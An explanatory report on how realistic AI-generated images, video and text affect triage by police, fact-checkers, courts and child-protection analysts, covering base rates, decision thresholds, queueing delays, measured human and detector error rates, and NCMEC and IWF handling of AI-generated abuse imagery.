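# How realistic AI-generated content changes what investigators, fact-checkers and courts spend their time on

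## Why checking is scarce and what changes when fakes look real

Police officers, fact-checkers and judges use photographs, recordings and written claims to work out what happened and whether anyone needs help. They receive far more of this material than they can examine, so they have always had to choose what to check, and some of what they checked has always been forged. Generative AI, software that produces images, video, audio or text on request, has made convincing forgeries easy to make, but careful checking still takes a trained person's time. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that generating a fake takes fewer resources than authenticating an item thoroughly.

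That imbalance does harm even when the fakes fool nobody. An investigator who exposes a fake has still spent the afternoon on an event that never happened, and gets to the next real report that much later.

### Terms

Synthetic content means images, video, audio or text that generative AI made wholly or in part. "AI-edited" is a clearer term for a real recording altered with AI. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, defines synthetic content more broadly to include anything that algorithms have significantly altered. There is no sharp boundary. Gazis and colleagues describe a range from cropping and colour correction, through erasing a banner from a news picture, to generating whole videos from a line of text.

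Synthetic items are indistinguishable from real ones when neither people nor available software, examining only the item itself, can tell the two apart much better than by guessing. Evidence from outside the item can still help identify a visually perfect fake. For example, someone may have posted it from an account opened the day before, or a reporter on the street where it shows a fire may see nothing burning.

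Four technical tools come up throughout the cases. A detector is software that estimates from an item's content whether AI made or altered it. A watermark is a signal that a generator places in content while producing it, and that matching software can read later. A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about what device or program made the file and how people edited it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and investigators use hashes to recognise copies of files they already know. (A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so its hash matches nothing on the list and somebody has to look at it.)

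A false positive is a real item wrongly judged synthetic, and a false negative is a synthetic item wrongly judged real. Researchers disagree about which term refers to which error. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study of how viewers respond to manipulated clips, reports that viewers accepted 26.68% of manipulated clips as genuine. It calls this the "false positive rate", but it is a false negative rate under the definitions used here. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, avoid the confusion by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

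### AI use, real events and real danger

People who call an item fake may be answering whether someone used AI to make it, whether the event it shows happened, or whether a real person is in danger. The answers can differ, and each question needs different evidence to settle it.

In January 2026 federal agents shot a man named Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and a sharp still of the moment spread online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced the picture to a blurry frame of genuine video that someone had enhanced with AI (*AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*, 2026). The software had filled in missing detail incorrectly, leaving a kneeling agent without a head and merging a leg with a gun on the ground. A detector could have correctly flagged the picture as AI-edited, but an editor would have been wrong to conclude from this that no shooting had occurred.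 According to an AFP report in Energy Daily, the picture also led some users to claim that Pretti had a weapon in his right hand, while verified footage showed a phone.

Wu and colleagues describe a case in which someone posted a video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, with a label stating that AI had generated it. No bridge had collapsed, and the authorities detained the publisher despite the label, which disclosed the use of AI but did not correct the false claim of an emergency. People can also report an event that never happened without using AI, by putting a new caption on an old, genuine photograph. NIST warns that technical signs of authenticity may then create a false sense of trust.

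Whether a video is fake is a separate question from whether a person is in danger. Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home in the Tucson area in early 2026, and her family asked whoever had taken her for proof that she was alive. Ortutay and White (2026), in *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated*, report that Heith Janke, the FBI chief in Phoenix, said at a news conference that investigators could no longer accept a video as proof of life. Police had not said that they had received a deepfake (a synthetic or AI-edited recording of a real person), but the possibility of one already made a video weaker evidence that she was alive. A kidnapper who really held her could also have sent a fabricated video, so exposing it as fake would not have shown that she was safe.

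Three news organisations had given investigators purported ransom notes. "Everything has to be run to ground," the former FBI agent Katherine Schweit told Ortutay and White. The FBI later discounted some of the notes as extortion attempts and was still evaluating others, according to PBS News' *Tell us where to look for her*.

Sometimes a quick check can show whether someone is in danger. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) warns of "virtual kidnapping", in which criminals alter photographs from social media and demand ransom for people they have not kidnapped. The notice lists flaws to look for in the picture, such as a missing tattoo, but it also advises families to try to contact the person before considering any payment. If the person answers the phone, the picture no longer matters. Nobody could reach Nancy Guthrie this way, which is a large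 part of why every note took work to check.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that each verification method supports only a limited claim, which restricts how anyone may use the result. A detector score can justify checking an item sooner but still be far too weak to support a public accusation. A valid provenance record can show how a file changed hands without establishing that the scene in it took place.

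### A queue of 10,000 items

Triage means deciding which items to examine first, later or never when there are too many to examine them all. How well it works depends on the base rate, the share of items in the queue that are real before examination begins.

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 real items and 9,000 synthetic ones, and staff can examine only 1,000 in total. Suppose also that every synthetic item depicts an event that never happened, and that an examination always gives the right answer. If staff pick at random, they will examine about 100 real items and about 900 that depict events that never happened.

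Now give them a detector that flags 90% of synthetic items and 5% of real ones. It flags 8,100 synthetic and 50 real items. That leaves 1,850 unflagged, of which 950 are real. Staff who draw their 1,000 from the unflagged pile will reach about 514 real items (1,000 × 950/1,850), five times as many as before. The price is the 50 real items in the flagged pile, which nobody will open. Weaker detectors give less and cost more:

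| Detector | Unflagged items | Real items among them | Real items staff reach | Real items set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Flags 90% of synthetic, 5% of real | 1,850 | 950 | 514 | 50 |
| Flags 60% of synthetic, 30% of real | 4,300 | 700 | 163 | 300 |
| Flags 50% of each | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 500 |

In the bottom row, the detector flags real and fake items equally often, which is what "indistinguishable" means in practice. The unflagged pile therefore has the same mix as the whole queue, and the gain disappears. Staff are arguably worse off than with no detector, because 500 real items are now flagged as possible fakes. The 5% assumed in the second row is also generous. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), detectors with alarm thresholds set on modern fakes flagged between 17% and 91% of real smartphone photos.

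Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In a queue that is 90% fake, a program that calls every item fake is right 90% of the time but finds no real items. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, warns of the same problem in its own test set, which is 79% fake.

The meaning of a flag also shifts with the mix of the queue. If a share π of items is synthetic, and a detector flags a share T of synthetic items and a share F of real ones, then the proportion of flagged items that are in fact synthetic is

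πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Jia and colleagues calculate how often flags are correct when fakes are rare. If 1% of items are synthetic, T is 90% and F is 1%, only about 48% of flagged items are synthetic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same two rates to a hypothetical defence facing one attack in 10,000 interactions, and only 0.9% of its interventions stop an attack. In the 10,000-item queue, 8,100 of the detector's 8,150 flags (99.4%) are correct, but mostly because the queue is full of fakes. With the same detector, 95% of flags would be correct if half the items were real, and 15% if only 1% were synthetic.

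More fakes mean staff reach fewer real items, even when the detector stays just as accurate. If the number of synthetic items doubles to 18,000 and nothing else changes, staff using the good detector reach about 345 real items instead of 514. Staff picking at random reach about 53.

When examining the content no longer helps, staff have to sort by other signals, such as who sent the item, whether anything else corroborates it, and how urgent it seems. Like a detector, these signals have error rates. Suppose staff already know the senders of 400 of the real items and 600 of the synthetic ones (people do forward fakes in good faith). Examining only those 1,000 items finds 400 real ones, four times as many as a random 1,000 would be expected to contain. But the 600 real items from strangers go unread, including any from frightened people contacting the police for the first time.

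### How sure staff must be before dismissing an item

Setting an item aside is a bet, and the stakes on the two sides are rarely equal. Let p be the probability that an item is fake, D the cost of dismissing a real item, and B the cost of believing a fake. Dismissing the item goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of dismissal is (1 − p)D. Believing it goes wrong with probability p, so the expected cost of belief is pB. Dismissal is the cheaper choice when

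(1 − p)D < pB, which rearranges to p > D/(D + B).

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If dismissing a real item is 99 times as costly as believing a fake, the threshold is 99B/(99B + B), or 99%, and staff should act even on an item that is 98% likely to be fake. The same logic applies in insurance and card fraud. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much more than refusing a legitimate one. Elkan counts wasted time as a cost, so B should include the hours that staff lose on a fake. He also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, so D and B should each be the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one for the same item.

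The p in this rule must be the probability of whatever makes the error harmful. The 10,000-item queue example assumes that an item is synthetic exactly when the event it shows never happened. That assumption fails for the Minneapolis still, and someone who used a detector's 99% probability of "synthetic" as p would have dismissed a real shooting.

*Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, derives the same kind of threshold for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court needs a probability of guilt above 90%. The entry cautions that the threshold does not fix the ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals, because that ratio depends on how the probabilities are spread across cases. The same applies to flagged content. In the worked example, dismissing every flagged item discards 50 real items along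 with 8,100 fakes, so one in 163 dismissed items is real. A different queue under the same 99% threshold would give a different figure.

Staff may dismiss the flagged pile, but the margin is narrow: an item in it is 99.4% likely to be fake, and the threshold is 99%. If wrongly dismissing a real item were 199 times as bad as wrongly believing a fake one, the threshold would rise to 99.5% and staff could not dismiss the pile. In the half-real queue, a flagged item is only 95% likely to be fake, which is well below either threshold.

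Staff can also check an item instead of simply believing or dismissing it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) analyses the equivalent choice in medicine, using two thresholds instead of one. A doctor should withhold treatment when disease is improbable enough, treat without testing when it is probable enough, and test only in between. Let B be the loss from believing a fake, D the loss from dismissing a real item, and C the loss assigned to the effort of checking. If checks are always right, checking is the best option when the probability that an item is fake lies between C/B and 1 − C/D. With B = 1, D = 99 and C = 0.5, that range is 50% to about 99.5%. The flagged items fall inside it, so staff would ideally check all 8,150 of them, but they have only 1,000 examinations for all items, flagged or not.

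Each check leaves staff less time for other items, so it makes sense to rank items by the probability that they are real multiplied by the harm of missing them. In the example, an unflagged item is about 51% likely to be real and a flagged one about 0.6%. Staff should therefore check a flagged item first only if missing it would do roughly 84 times as much harm as missing an unflagged one. The difference could be that large if a child's life depends on the flagged item and the unflagged one is a misleading holiday photograph.

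One objection to this reasoning is that it judges a single case by the statistics of its group. The *Legal Probabilism* entry discusses a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and nothing identifies the one who took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that a court could not convict him on that alone. A video in a queue known to be 99% fake is in much the same position. Some theorists call the reluctance to convict a bias, and point out that courts accept eyewitnesses, who are often unreliable. Others answer that a case resting only on a statistic is suspiciously thin, which should itself lower the probability of guilt.

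The objection seems weaker for triage than for verdicts, because choosing what to open first condemns nobody and staff can reverse the choice. It regains its force when items left for later are never opened. Staff who never open anything from the dismissed pile also cannot find out that the base rate has changed, so it is probably worth examining a few of those items at random.

### Why a little more volume causes long delays

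The example treats the queue as a fixed pile. Real queues keep filling, and what matters for delay is how close arrivals come to capacity. In the simplest mathematical model, the average time an item spends in the system, waiting and examination together, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If an office can examine 100 items a day and 90 arrive, the average delay is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours if the office works round the clock. If 99 arrive, the average delay is a full day. A 10% rise in arrivals has made the delay ten times longer and raised the average number of items in the office from 9 to 99. This happens because only spare capacity can clear the backlog when items arrive in a cluster. With capacity for 10 extra examinations a day, a backlog of 20 items takes about two days to clear. With capacity for only one extra, it takes about twenty.

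Slower checking lengthens delays just as extra volume does. If fakes become good enough that every examination takes a tenth longer, the office's capacity falls from 100 items a day to about 91. With arrivals still at 90 a day, the average time an item spends in the system rises from 2.4 hours to slightly more than a day.

The model assumes one examiner working on one item at a time. Items arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Examination times also vary at random, with many short and a few very long (an exponential distribution). No item leaves the queue unexamined, the examiner can process items faster than they arrive on average, and the office has run long enough for the averages to settle. Most of these assumptions don't hold in actual offices. Hoaxes tend to come in bursts after a disaster, which makes waits longer than the formula gives. Waits would be shorter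 if several examiners shared one queue or if examination times varied less. The figures are illustrative, like those for the 10,000 items, but more realistic models also show waits rising steeply near full capacity.

When more items arrive than staff can examine, the backlog keeps growing and the delay has no stable average. An office that can examine 100 items a day but receives 110 falls 10 further behind every day, or 3,650 in a year, and some items will never be examined, whatever order staff choose. Taking urgent items first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the rest. It also works only while staff can tell which items are urgent, because a hoax that imitates an emergency will go to the front of the queue.

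## How well people and software can still tell

The 10,000-item example used invented error rates. In 2026, researchers measured real ones in several studies of untrained adults, lawyers, an online forum, general-purpose AI models and dedicated detectors. The scores are mostly poor, and the studies disagree about whether people are too trusting or too suspicious.

### People judging alone

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did modestly worse than chance overall, and the difference was statistically significant. They performed at chance on images and audio and below chance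 on video and text. Participants with legal training did no better than those without it.

People who could see no difference would get about half the answers right. A lower score suggests that participants did notice differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them, perhaps by treating shaky camera work as a sign of AI. With 28 items spread over four media, a couple of odd-looking genuine videos could also pull the video score below 50%.

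In practice, the direction of people's errors matters more than their overall accuracy. Participants too readily accepted synthetic images and audio, and too readily dismissed genuine video and text. Two clerks who each sort 100 real and 100 synthetic items could both get half of them right but make different errors. If one calls 80% of everything real and the other calls 80% of everything fake, the first accepts 80 fakes and rejects 20 real items, while the second accepts 20 fakes and rejects 80 real items. In an office looking for people in danger, the second clerk does far more harm. In court, accepting a fake lets a forgery count as evidence, and rejecting a real item discredits a genuine recording.

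*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports a narrower test, based on the kind of photographs that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. It used 200 authentic pictures of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each picture, and six image generators used the descriptions to produce 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Then 136 adults without forensic training each judged 10 real and 10 synthetic images, knowing that some might be synthetic. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8% of the time. They mistook 35.8% of the real photographs for synthetic ones and 34.6% of the synthetic images for real ones.

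Those averages depend heavily on the generator. Participants caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also called 35.8% of real photographs fake, and people who saw no difference would call synthetic ones fake at the same rate. Participants could therefore apparently still see a small difference in the Gemini images. Tan and colleagues call the 48.5% indistinguishable from chance, but that wrongly compares it with 50% instead of 35.8%.

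Participants rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often citing creases, warping or crooked text, which are normal on till paper. With damaged electronics, the more common error was accepting synthetic pictures as real, which happened with 43.1% of them. Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues interpret a long response as a sign that the viewer cannot tell whether the image is real.

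The two studies conflict on whether a person's confidence predicts their accuracy. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that it was a weak guide, and that participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. In the study of evidence photographs, accuracy rose from about 30% at the second-lowest confidence level to 82% at the highest. The difference in material may explain the conflict, but a manager would be unwise to rely on staff members' confidence without first testing them on the kind of item they handle.

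In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips of one person speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the synthetic ones, which came from seven recent generators. They tended to trust video, whereas participants in the Florida State study tended to dismiss it. Probably neither tendency holds for video in general.

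Volunteers in that study could barely tell real clips from those that LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real clip. They called the generated clips fake 25.2% of the time and the real ones fake 24.0% of the time. Several detectors still rated most of the generated clips as more likely to be fake than real clips.

### People judging together

Groups seem to do somewhat better. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post an image or clip and others argue about whether AI made it. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied posts whose submitters already knew the answer and sent it privately to a moderating program, which withheld it for 12 hours. Over roughly a year, 285 of these posts had a confirmed answer and enough comments for the program to calculate a group verdict. The group was right on 72.3% of them, while calling every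 post real would have been right on 58%.

Forum members were too suspicious. They called 55 of 166 real posts AI-generated (33%) and missed 24 of 119 synthetic ones (20%). The odds that they would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month, while their record on synthetic posts appeared to improve at a similar pace, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Members became more inclined to call any post AI-generated, without getting better at telling the difference. Elmas cannot separate the possible causes, which include better generators, changing habits on the forum and a different mix of posts.

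Looking for the picture's source helped more than studying the picture itself. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons described a check such as a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the program's summaries of group discussions mentioned evidence of this kind. One member who finds the original can settle the argument for everybody. A confident but mistaken claim about the source can sway a discussion just as easily, and since members read one another's comments, their verdicts aren't independent. The 3.9% is probably low for people in general, because the forum bans posting the answer to these challenges.

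### AI models and dedicated detectors

Tan and colleagues gave the same 1,400 evidence images to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None labelled a real photograph as synthetic, but on average they missed 55.9% of the synthetic images, and 94.1% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. All four models date from around the end of 2025, and the researchers expect exact figures like these to be out of date within weeks.

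The models could distinguish synthetic images from real ones better than their verdicts suggest. When the researchers combined each model's answer and stated confidence into a single score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Its verdicts understated this ability because its cut-off for answering "synthetic" was very cautious. Stated confidence alone was a misleading guide to accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 of 7, but 29% of the time at level 7.

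Asking several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to miss the same images. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic photographs, compared with about 10% expected from independent errors. People made different mistakes from the models. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh diced tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it as real. Even so, most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of images.

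Three detectors built to find AI images did worse than the general models on the same images. The best of the three caught 9.2% of the 1,200 synthetic images, and UnivFD caught none. The detectors seldom flagged real photographs, but this is weak evidence that they can tell real from synthetic, because they seldom flagged any image.

Part of the trouble lies in choosing the threshold, the score at which a detector flags an item as fake. *LAION-Mobile* reports that UnivFD, with its threshold set using older fakes, flagged just 0.2% of real smartphone photographs but caught essentially no modern fakes. With the threshold reset using modern fakes, it flagged 39.1% of the same real photographs. An office that bought the software because of the 0.2% figure would learn about the 39.1% figure only after it had wrongly discarded real items.

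Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50%. On modern AI images, none of the twelve detectors in *LAION-Mobile* exceeded 62.4%, and five fell below 50%. Shykula and colleagues found similar results for video. The best of nine detectors scored 69.7% on their clips, and one that had scored 94.3% on an earlier collection scored only 49.8%.

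Detectors also perform poorly on material from real cases. Lin, Lin and Walker (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested academic, government and commercial detectors on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but every detector struggled, and simple manipulations could defeat them, especially on video. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. They report that detectors with 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++, a standard collection from 2019, fall to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes.

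This gap is at least two years old. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarizes the results of *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test on fakes that circulated during 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. In *VendorBench-100*, the five commercial services tested had better typical scores than seven general AI models and 24 open-source detectors. That comparison used only 21 real images, though, so each additional real image wrongly flagged as fake raises a tool's false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

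### Why detectors get worse

Many image generators build a picture by enlarging a small internal version of it, which leaves faint patterns in the fine detail. A detector trained on such pictures learns to recognize those patterns. A newer generator that enlarges differently, or has a different design, leaves other traces that the detector was not trained to recognize.

Shykula and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining their best detector, which had originally learned from FaceForensics++, a dataset largely of swapped and manipulated faces. After they retrained it on clips from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its average AUC on speaking scenes held out of training rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. On videos from Veo 3.1, a generator absent from its training data, AUC rose from 76.6% to 95.6%. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, but newer data doesn't reliably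 fix it. Training on clips from Wan 2.2 barely changed the average, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3%. People running detectors also can't know in advance which generator a hoaxer will use.

Compression makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and many of the traces are in that detail. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs the traces further. Each time someone forwards a clip through an app that re-encodes it, the evidence may get weaker even though the picture still looks fine. Gazis and colleagues add that processing can leave irregularities of its own, so a detector may flag a real video that has been shared many times. Yang and colleagues point to other obstacles on social platforms, including captions and stickers that cover part of a face, and filters that smooth skin or enlarge eyes.

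A detection program can also score well on tests without learning to tell real pictures from fakes. Suppose every real picture in its training collection has been JPEG-compressed and every fake comes uncompressed from a generator. The program could score almost perfectly by recognising compression, but would then fail when someone compressed a fake. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

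### Measured error rates in the queue

Suppose people as accurate as Tan and colleagues' participants first sort the earlier queue of 1,000 real and 9,000 synthetic items. They would wrongly flag 358 real items as synthetic, leaving 642 real and 3,114 synthetic items unflagged. If staff then examined 1,000 of the unflagged items at random, about 171 would be real, compared with 100 if they picked at random from the whole queue and 514 if they used the good detector described earlier.

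The table adds the average results of the four AI models and shows what happens if every fake comes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. For the last row, *LAION-Mobile* allowed each detector to flag 5% of real images, the same rate as the imagined detector. The best one caught 13.5% of fakes, compared with 90% for the imagined detector.

| First sort | Unflagged items | Real items among them | Real items staff reach | Real items set aside |
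|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, fakes from six generators | 3,756 | 642 | 171 | 358 |
| AI models, fakes from six generators | 6,031 | 1,000 | 166 | 0 |
| People, fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 5,277 | 642 | 122 | 358 |
| AI models, fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 9,469 | 1,000 | 106 | 0 |
| Best of twelve image detectors | 8,735 | 950 | 109 | 50 |

On the mixed fakes, the AI models lead staff to almost as many real items as people do, and they set no real items aside as fake. That clearly makes them the better choice for a rescue service, even though they miss more than half of the fakes. However, a perfect record on 200 photographs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean setting aside up to 15 real items in this queue. Against the strongest generator, the models are barely better than picking at random.

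The table also leaves out the time needed for the first sort. A typical answer in the experiment took about 42 seconds. At that speed, one person would need about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to look at all 10,000 items before starting the first proper examination.

### From the laboratory to a working office

Every row of the table assumes that error rates stay the same when the proportion of fakes changes, but people's error rates probably change too. Participants in both the photograph and the video experiments saw equal numbers of real and synthetic items. Shykula and colleagues did not tell their participants about the split, but most still called about half the clips real. Staff who know that nine items in ten are fake would presumably flag more of everything, so they would catch more fakes and wrongly flag more real items than the table shows. The growing suspicion on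 r/RealOrAI suggests that such a shift can happen without people getting better at telling real from fake.

The choice of test items can make fakes seem easier or harder to detect than they are in practice. Tan and colleagues used whatever each generator produced, without selection. A careful forger would make twenty versions and send the best, while a lazy one might send something with a visible watermark.

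A more basic objection is that professionals don't work under these test conditions. Tan and colleagues disabled zooming and supplied no case file, testimony or history of the parties, and they warn against applying their figures to judges or trained examiners. A fact-checker can look for the first upload of a clip or call somebody who lives on the street it shows. Lawyers did no better than other people at judging an item by its content, but legal training doesn't teach that skill. The result is little evidence of how well a lawyer would do with a week to investigate and the power to demand the phone that made the recording.

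That objection is strong for a full investigation but weaker for triage, when staff decide which of 10,000 items to open first. Triage is close to the laboratory task because staff have little context and less than a minute for each item. Professionals run the checks that give them their advantage only later, on the items they choose.

Some outside checks take so little work that they could be done earlier. Elmas suggests that platforms run an automatic reverse image search as soon as someone posts an item. This would catch old photographs with new captions and clear some genuine pictures by finding where they first appeared. The search will find nothing for a clip that was made an hour ago and hasn't been posted elsewhere, whether it was filmed or generated.

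## Child abuse images and the search for real victims

Hashes, like reverse image searches, don't help with new pictures. This matters to investigators looking for sexually abused children, because a picture nobody has seen before may show a child who is still being abused. Generative AI adds to the number of new pictures. Some show no real child, while others put a real child in a scene that never took place.

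### From a platform's report to a search for a child

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it on their services. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house for police in the United States and about 170 other countries and territories. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million files attached. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of these, and companies sent the rest of the reports.

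Companies can find known material by comparing hashes, and NCMEC shares more than 12 million of them with 78 companies. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar. The software reports a match when two hashes are close enough to meet a threshold the company sets. A loose threshold catches cropped and recompressed copies but also matches some innocent pictures.

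NCMEC runs its own comparison of incoming files to find duplicates. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, as were 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos. Repeats therefore made up about 62% of the images and videos. Analysts label suspected abuse files with details such as the type of content and the child's apparent age, and software then recognises copies automatically. Imagery of one child has turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, so this saves analysts a great deal of repeat viewing.

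The reports then go to police. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company supplied enough information to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. A report is "informational" if the company supplied too little, or if the imagery is already circulating widely. In 2025 NCMEC staff and systems flagged more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

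John Richardson, a child abuse detective in Portland, told the television station KATU that police there lack the staff to follow up every tip. "We investigate probably 20% of the cyber tips that come in," he said, according to Hoodline's *AI-Powered Predators Swamp Portland Cops With Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026).

If the child is unknown, specialists try to identify and locate them by studying the background, the sound and the data stored in the file, and by looking for other pictures from the same place. Some of this work begins with a suspect's computer instead of a report. Thorn (2025), a non-profit that makes software for these investigations, describes officers searching huge collections on seized devices for clues to a child's identity.

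### Why new images take the most work

A hash match may lead an analyst to records showing that police found the child years ago. An unmatched file has no such records. It could be a new photograph, an old one that its owner has only now shared, or an AI-generated image, and hash matching does not distinguish between them.

Hashing saves work because offenders share the same files repeatedly, so one careful review covers every later copy. NCMEC analysts look at a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies. Someone with an image generator can make a thousand different pictures, and analysts have to review each one. Hashing those pictures helps if people share them, but not if offenders keep generating new ones. Heavy editing can also stop an old photograph from matching its hash, so police may mistake a case they closed long ago for a new one.

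Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, used to look for an overly polished finish as a rough sign that an image was AI-generated. In 2025 they found that this no longer worked, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that its experts can often identify some pictures as synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened.

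Analysts' memory of what did or didn't happen to a child is evidence from outside the picture, and it is probably much stronger than a detector score. But it helps only with children the analysts already know, and police most need to know whether an image is real when nobody has identified the child.

The companies that send the reports could help by labelling AI-generated files, and NCMEC's form has had an option for this since October 2023. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, companies had marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated by the end of 2025, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000. Staff therefore had to find at least 93% of the files identified as AI-generated themselves.

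Companies may sometimes leave off the "AI" label through carelessness, but they can also have good reason not to use it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) points out that a company may lack the data to tell whether an image is AI-generated, or may fear putting the label on a picture of a child in imminent danger. Although a missing label creates extra work for everyone who handles the image later, a wrong one could mean that a real child's case is left until last.

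### When AI was used and the child is real

An abuse image labelled "AI" may still have a real victim. In *Politiet ser en økning av KI-generert overgrepsmateriale* ("Police see an increase in AI-generated abuse material"), Løndal and Edvardsen (2026) interviewed Thea Muri, an investigator in Norway's Sør-Øst police district. Police could easily establish that AI had produced one picture on her screen, but it was harder to find out whether the child in it existed, because some of the material is wholly synthetic and some incorporates photographs of real children.

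In a common type of case, someone takes an ordinary photograph of a child, perhaps from a school or a family's social media page, and alters it to make it sexual. The child is real even though the event in the picture is invented, and the person who made it may live nearby. Investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025, according to NCMEC. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. An officer who closed such a case because the image was AI-generated would have missed both the child and the offender.

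British children report similar cases themselves through Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures cover other kinds of image editing as well as AI, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

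Offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real abuse, which may still be going on. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that the editing may erase or obscure details that investigators use to identify a child or a location. It could presumably also add details that suggest the wrong place. As with the Minneapolis still, a detector could correctly identify the use of AI, but that result would not show police whether the child is safe.

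A third group of images shows victims whom police identified long ago. The IWF has found versions of image generators that offenders trained on pictures of a woman now in her twenties, who was abused between the ages of three and eight. Police don't need to locate her, but the new pictures harm her again, and police still need to find the person making them.

An AI-generated image that depicts no real child can still lead police to one, because its maker may have access to children or keep photographs of real abuse on the same computer. Police can sometimes start with the account that sent the file and work out later how it was made. This works when the company has supplied the user's details, which is one reason a report with little information takes so much more work to investigate than a full one.

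### What each mistake costs

In its report, the IWF warns that staff may overlook a child who needs rescuing or spend their time on a synthetic case. The IWF calls the first error a false negative, whereas the term used here is "false positive".

Searching for a child who doesn't exist mainly wastes time, but an overloaded unit could have spent that time searching for real children. Suppose a team can carry out 25 full searches a year and that half of its searches for real children succeed. If all 25 pictures are real, the team can expect to find 12 or 13 children. If five are synthetic, it can expect to find 10, so two or three children lose their chance of rescue that year.

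If the team instead dismisses five real pictures as synthetic and spends the hours on five other real ones, it can still expect to find 12 or 13 children. But it has lost control over which children it looks for, and the one in most danger may be in one of the dismissed pictures. A child further down the queue still has a chance of reaching the top, while one whose picture is wrongly labelled synthetic may have no chance unless another picture turns up.

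The errors also differ in how visible they are. A wasted search may eventually end when somebody finds the source picture or the program that made the image. Nobody reopens a file dismissed as fake, so an agency could make this mistake for years and still have very good statistics. Counting the hours lost to fakes therefore measures only the less serious error.

### How much of the material is synthetic

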